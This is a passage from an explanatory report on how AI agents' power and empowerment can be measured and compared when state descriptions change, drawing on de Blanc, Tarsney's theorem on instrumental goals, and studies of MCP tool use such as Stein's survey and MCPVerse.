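To find φ, the method also uses a second map from the old states to the new ones. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as predicting in the new model directly. The same should hold when starting from an old state, and both models should predict similar observations. De Blanc searches for the two maps that minimise the total error, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. The method is a relaxed form of bisimulation, which requires the predictions to match exactly.

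In de Blanc's example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then discovers that the corridor has five. The agent can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The best map from the new corridor to the old one matches each end to the same end, so the goal is still to reach the right-hand end. The new second square maps to the old second square, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle square is split almost evenly, with a probability of 0.503 for the old second square and 0.496 for the old third.

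This split does no harm when the goal is to reach the end. But if the goal were to stand on the second of the four squares, the new second square would have a value of 1 and the new middle square about 0.5. The map gives no reason to think that standing on the middle square would half satisfy the original goal. The 0.5 reflects uncertainty about which old square the new one corresponds to, and that question may have no correct answer.

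The search also adds ambiguity. It found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. An agent that stopped at a different one might translate the same goal differently.

Goals about things the agent can't observe are harder still. Suppose the agent sends a message that is equally likely to be delivered or lost, and nothing the agent later sees depends on which happened. De Blanc wants the map to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of their states, so matching "delivered" with "lost" fits as well as matching it with "delivered". A goal of getting messages delivered could turn into a goal of getting them lost. Many effects on other people are like this, because the agent never finds out about them.

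The method also requires the agent's possible actions and observations to stay the same, so it can't handle a new API call in its current form. De Blanc lists replaced sensors and motors and steps of different lengths among the open problems, and calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

People sometimes settle such questions by asking what the old concept was for. In the comments on Turner's post, Kaj Sotala gives an example from American law, which traditionally held that landowners controlled everything above their land "to an indefinite extent, upwards". After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld this, partly because every transcontinental flight would otherwise risk countless trespass suits. The old concept of land ownership didn't determine the answer, so the court considered the consequences of each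 interpretation.

Turner liked the idea but didn't see how people can consult their values during a crisis that leaves them undefined. Sotala thought that people's core values, such as feeling safe or loved, usually survive. A company's rules may be easier to reinterpret than a person's deepest values, because somebody can usually explain why the company adopted them. If an old rule says "don't alter customer records" and new software stores a summary of each customer's calls, the company can decide whether the summary counts as a record by asking whether a false summary could harm the customer.

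## Which comparisons between agents survive a change of description?

An evaluator who can't settle on one state description can still rank some pairs of agents, most clearly when one agent can do everything the other can, and possibly more.

### When one agent can do everything the other can

Suppose agents A and B start from the same situation in the same world and have the same number of steps. Suppose also that A can take every action that B can, with the same effects, and sees everything that B sees. Then, under every state description, A's reachable set contains B's, and A's empowerment and POWER are at least as high as B's.

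The proof is short because A can copy anything B does. If B can reach a state, A can reach it in the same way, however finely the model divides states. Empowerment is a maximum over ways of choosing actions, and every way open to B is also open to A. As for POWER, A can collect at least as much reward as B under any reward function by following B's best policy, so its average is at least as high too. (The starting reward that POWER subtracts is the same for both.)

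The same argument covers one agent before and after it gains a permission, which is probably its most common practical use.

The evaluator has to compare actions by what they do rather than by their names. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software, a "server" is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools. GitHub (2025) merged 13 of the tools on its server into four, each with a setting that selects the operation. None of the old names appears among the new ones, so comparing names would wrongly suggest that neither version includes the other. Carey's *Code Mode* describes a server for the internet company Cloudflare that covers more than 2,500 API operations with two tools, one for searching the documentation and one for running code. One call to the code tool can chain several operations, so a fair comparison also has to count steps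 the same way for both agents.

Relative reachability doesn't follow the same rule. It measures loss, so an agent with more abilities can have a higher or a lower score. In the toy workspace, suppose A can delete files and send the message, while B can only delete files. If each deletes one file, A loses access to 8 of the 16 states and B to 4, for scores of 0.5 and 0.25. If A could also restore files, its score would be 0.

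### When people treat the two agents differently

The assumption that both agents act in the same world can easily fail when they work through people. Suppose B can only email the manager to recommend invoices for payment, while A can also pay them. The manager follows B's recommendations 90% of the time but A's only 70%, because she is wary of anyone who can do both. By the same calculation as in the earlier invoice example, B has 0.53 bits of empowerment over the manager's decision and A has 0.12. The proof doesn't cover this case, because A's email no longer has the same effect as B's.

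In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives an example of how much one person's power can depend on others. A group orders a pizza, and everyone is so deferential that they would accept any topping someone suggested. Each person then has complete power over the pizza, but would lose it if the others became willing to object.

### When more tools lead to worse results

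These measures rate the best possible use of an agent's actions, and a particular model may fall far short of it. In *MCPVerse*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models 250 tasks and varied how many tools they could use. The smallest toolset had only the tools the task required, and each larger one included the smaller ones. The table shows the success rates of three models.

| Model | Only the tools required | More than 220 tools | More than 550 tools |
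|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 62.3% | 62.4% | 44.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 31.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 46.8% | 32.2% | not tested |

Empowerment can't fall from left to right, since a perfect agent could ignore the extra tools, but the models' success often fell. Qwen3 probably improved in the middle column because the extra tools gave it new ways to solve the tasks.

These models are old by late 2026, and the problem seems to have shrunk. *ComplexMCP* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-Flash and Claude-Opus-4 largely handled irrelevant tools, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 clearly got worse once there were more than 300.

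Showing a model more tools can still make it less likely to pick the right one. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) used a search system to choose which tools to show Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the search system ranked the right tool first, the model picked it every time if it saw only that tool, but 94.9% of the time if it saw five. However, showing five gave a higher overall success rate (73.3% compared with 65.0%) because the longer list was more likely to contain the right tool.

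An agent may also decline to use an ability it has. Thorstad points out that money is useful for many of a person's goals, but it doesn't follow that the person would rob a bank if they could get away with it, since they may also care about other people and the rule of law.

### When one reachable set contains another

An evaluator may know which states two agents can reach under some description without knowing whether one agent can copy the other. Suppose agents C and D each have one step to deal with a customer's order. C can leave it open, cancel it or refund it as store credit. D can leave it open or refund it to any of five saved cards.

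| What the description records | States C can reach | States D can reach | Empowerment of C | Empowerment of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the order is open or closed | 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Whether it is open, refunded or cancelled | 3 | 2 | 1.58 bits | 1 bit |
| The same, plus where any refund went | 3 | 6 | 1.58 bits | 2.58 bits |

In the second row, C's reachable set contains D's. Coarsening the description can turn C's lead into a tie, as in the first row, but it can never put D ahead, because C can still reach every state that D can after states are merged. If the description is refined, C's set may no longer contain D's, because the two agents may have been reaching different parts of the same merged state. In the third row, "refunded" splits into store credit, which only C can give, and refunds to five cards, which only D can make.

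In a deterministic world, this kind of containment is also the only thing that guarantees an order under *every* description. Suppose D can reach at least two detailed states, and C can't reach one of them. A description that records only whether the world is in that state gives D 1 bit and C 0 bits. So C is guaranteed never to score below D only if it can reach everything D can at the finest level of detail that anyone might use. Agents X and Y, with their scratch field and administrator rights, can each reach detailed states that the other can't, which is why their order could reverse.

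When actions have chance outcomes, the evaluator has to compare the *lotteries* (lists of outcomes with their probabilities) that each agent can choose, because reachable sets don't include probabilities. If C can choose every lottery that D can, C has at least as much empowerment as D, and this too remains true under any coarsening.

Tarsney uses the same relation as the simplest definition of having more power, but notes that it will rarely rank a real agent's options. With most choices, the agent gains some possibilities and gives up others.

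### Why no score ranks every pair of options

Tarsney proves that no number that also ranks the remaining pairs can be used to predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose, which is one of the main reasons people want such a number.

The setting is a finite decision tree. The agent chooses at some points, chance determines what happens at others, and every path ends in one of at least three final outcomes. The agent assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, regardless of the path that led to it, and maximises its expected utility.

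Because the agent's utilities are unknown, Tarsney treats them as random and places three conditions on their distribution. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not change how likely an assignment of utilities is. Every region of possible assignments must have nonzero probability. The probability that the agent values all outcomes equally must be zero. A ranking of positions is a "convergent instrumental goal" if, under every distribution that meets these conditions, the agent is more likely than not to choose the higher-ranked of two positions, and equally likely to choose either if they are ranked equally.

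The lottery comparison still holds when the state description changes. If one position offers every lottery that a second position offers and at least one more, an agent is more likely to choose the first.

Tarsney then shows that no ranking of *all* positions can pass. The proof uses two positions that suit different kinds of agents. In the version with four outcomes, a company is about to pick one of four suppliers at random. In the first position, the agent can veto one supplier, which leaves the other three with a 1/3 chance each. In the second, it can favour one supplier, which then has a 1/2 chance while the others have 1/6 each.

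An agent that dislikes only one supplier prefers the veto, while an agent that likes only one supplier prefers to favour that supplier. The table gives their expected utilities, along with two of the usual scores (calculated for this report, not taken from Tarsney).

| | Veto one supplier | Favour one supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, one bad supplier | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expected utility, one good supplier | 0.33 | 0.5 |
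| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits |
| POWER, with independent uniform rewards | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Tarsney's conditions rule out distributions with only one kind of agent, but they allow distributions arbitrarily close to these. Under one such distribution nearly every agent takes the veto, and under another nearly every agent turns it down. Any ranking of the two options, including a tie, is therefore wrong for at least one of these distributions.

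Any single-number score has this problem, because any two numbers are either ranked or tied. Empowerment gives the veto twice the score of the other position, which would be a poor guide to what a hard-to-please agent wants. POWER avoids the problem only by assuming a distribution over goals, and a different distribution could break the tie at 0.60 in either direction. This argument keeps the list of outcomes fixed, so the problem would remain even if everyone agreed on a state description.

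The result concerns only the prediction of choices. A number could still be a fair measure of something else, such as how many bits of influence an agent has over the choice of supplier. The result also doesn't apply to an agent with "absolute power", which can bring about any outcome with certainty, because no expected-utility maximiser would prefer another position. But Tarsney notes that absolute power is arguably impossible if the list of outcomes is fine enough. In the toy workspace, the agent has absolute power over the 16 states at the start, and loses it once the description includes the random ticket number on the message.

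### Classifying tools instead of listing outcomes

A regulator might try to avoid the whole problem by looking at agents' tools. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, did this on a large scale for the UK's AI Security Institute. Stein collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted each tool into one of three classes:

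- **Perception** tools read data, for example by searching the internet.
- **Reasoning** tools analyse data or plan.
- **Action** tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money.

The model also classified each server by whether it gave access to a constrained environment, such as one company's API, or an unconstrained one, such as a web browser.

To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to download records. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period, although they were only 36% of all the tools. The share of tools for unconstrained environments rose from 41% to 50%. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Downloads are a rough guide to use because they count installations, not calls, and miss private tools and many remotely hosted ones.

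This is useful evidence that agents increasingly have tools for changing things, and Stein got it without listing any states. But the method still involves several choices about level of detail.

One choice is what counts as a tool. Stein counted the tools listed in each server's documentation, so the count depends on how a server packages its functions. GitHub merged 13 tools into four. Nine of the original tools were action tools, which write something, and four only read. Three of the new tools write and one reads, so the share of action tools rises from 69% to 75%, though an agent can do the same things as before. The effect on estimated use is larger, because Stein treats one installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. Installing the old set would add nine uses of action tools, while installing the new set would add three. Cloudflare's 2,500 operations would add at most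 two uses of any kind.

The classes are also very coarse. Agent X has a tool for writing in a scratch field and agent Y has one for changing administrator rights, and the method classes both as action tools in a constrained environment. A web browser gets a single label whatever an agent does with it. Stein acknowledges that this will make tool counts less informative if general-purpose tools keep spreading.

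Stein gives every tool on a server the same environment label. Human reviewers agreed with the model on 81% of the perception, reasoning and action labels, but on only 72% of the environment labels, where agreement is only fair after allowing for chance. To judge the stakes, Stein matched tools to occupations and used a survey of how much workers' decisions affect others. This can also mislead, because many of the medical tools process images and none of those Stein describes can authorise a prescription.

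Stein suggests that future studies could separate actions by how reversible they are, how much they change and how long their effects last. Those categories would be better, but whether an action is reversible depends on the state description, as with the edited phone number.

### What a published score should state

Most comparisons depend on choices like these, so a score is hard to interpret unless its publisher lists the choices behind it. The table shows what a report on agents C and D might contain.

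| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Description used for predictions | The order, the customer's saved cards and the number of API calls left |
| Descriptions used to distinguish outcomes | (1) open, refunded or cancelled; (2) the same, plus where any refund went |
| Interface | Each agent's permitted calls, what it sees in reply, and the software that runs it |
| Boundary | Login tokens belong to the environment; the agent's notes belong to the agent |
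| Horizon | One completed call, with no discount |
| Model of other people | A supervisor approves every refund, whatever has happened before |
| Empowerment under description 1 | C 1.58 bits, D 1 bit |
| Empowerment under description 2 | C 1.58 bits, D 2.58 bits |
| Does either agent include the other? | No |

A report on POWER or attainable utility would also need to give the reward functions or their distribution.

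The entry for the interface should cover more than a list of permissions, particularly if the score comes from logs of what an agent did. Anthropic tested a feature that lets a model search for tools when it needs them, instead of reading every tool's description at the start. The model could use the same tools either way, but accuracy rose with the feature from 49% to 74% for Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, found that the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice of harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. The choice of harness could still easily change the order of two similar models.

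The entry for other people matters most when an agent needs someone's approval, because a model with fixed replies, like the one in the table, leaves out any trust the agent loses.

Publishing scores under two descriptions shows readers whether the agents' ranking depends on a detail such as where a refund went. A developer could easily abuse this by trying twenty descriptions and publishing two that favour its own agent. Choosing both descriptions before calculating any scores would help, as would letting someone outside the company choose the second. The two should differ over something people disagree about. Even if the ranking is the same under both, a third description could still reverse it, unless one agent can do everything the other can.
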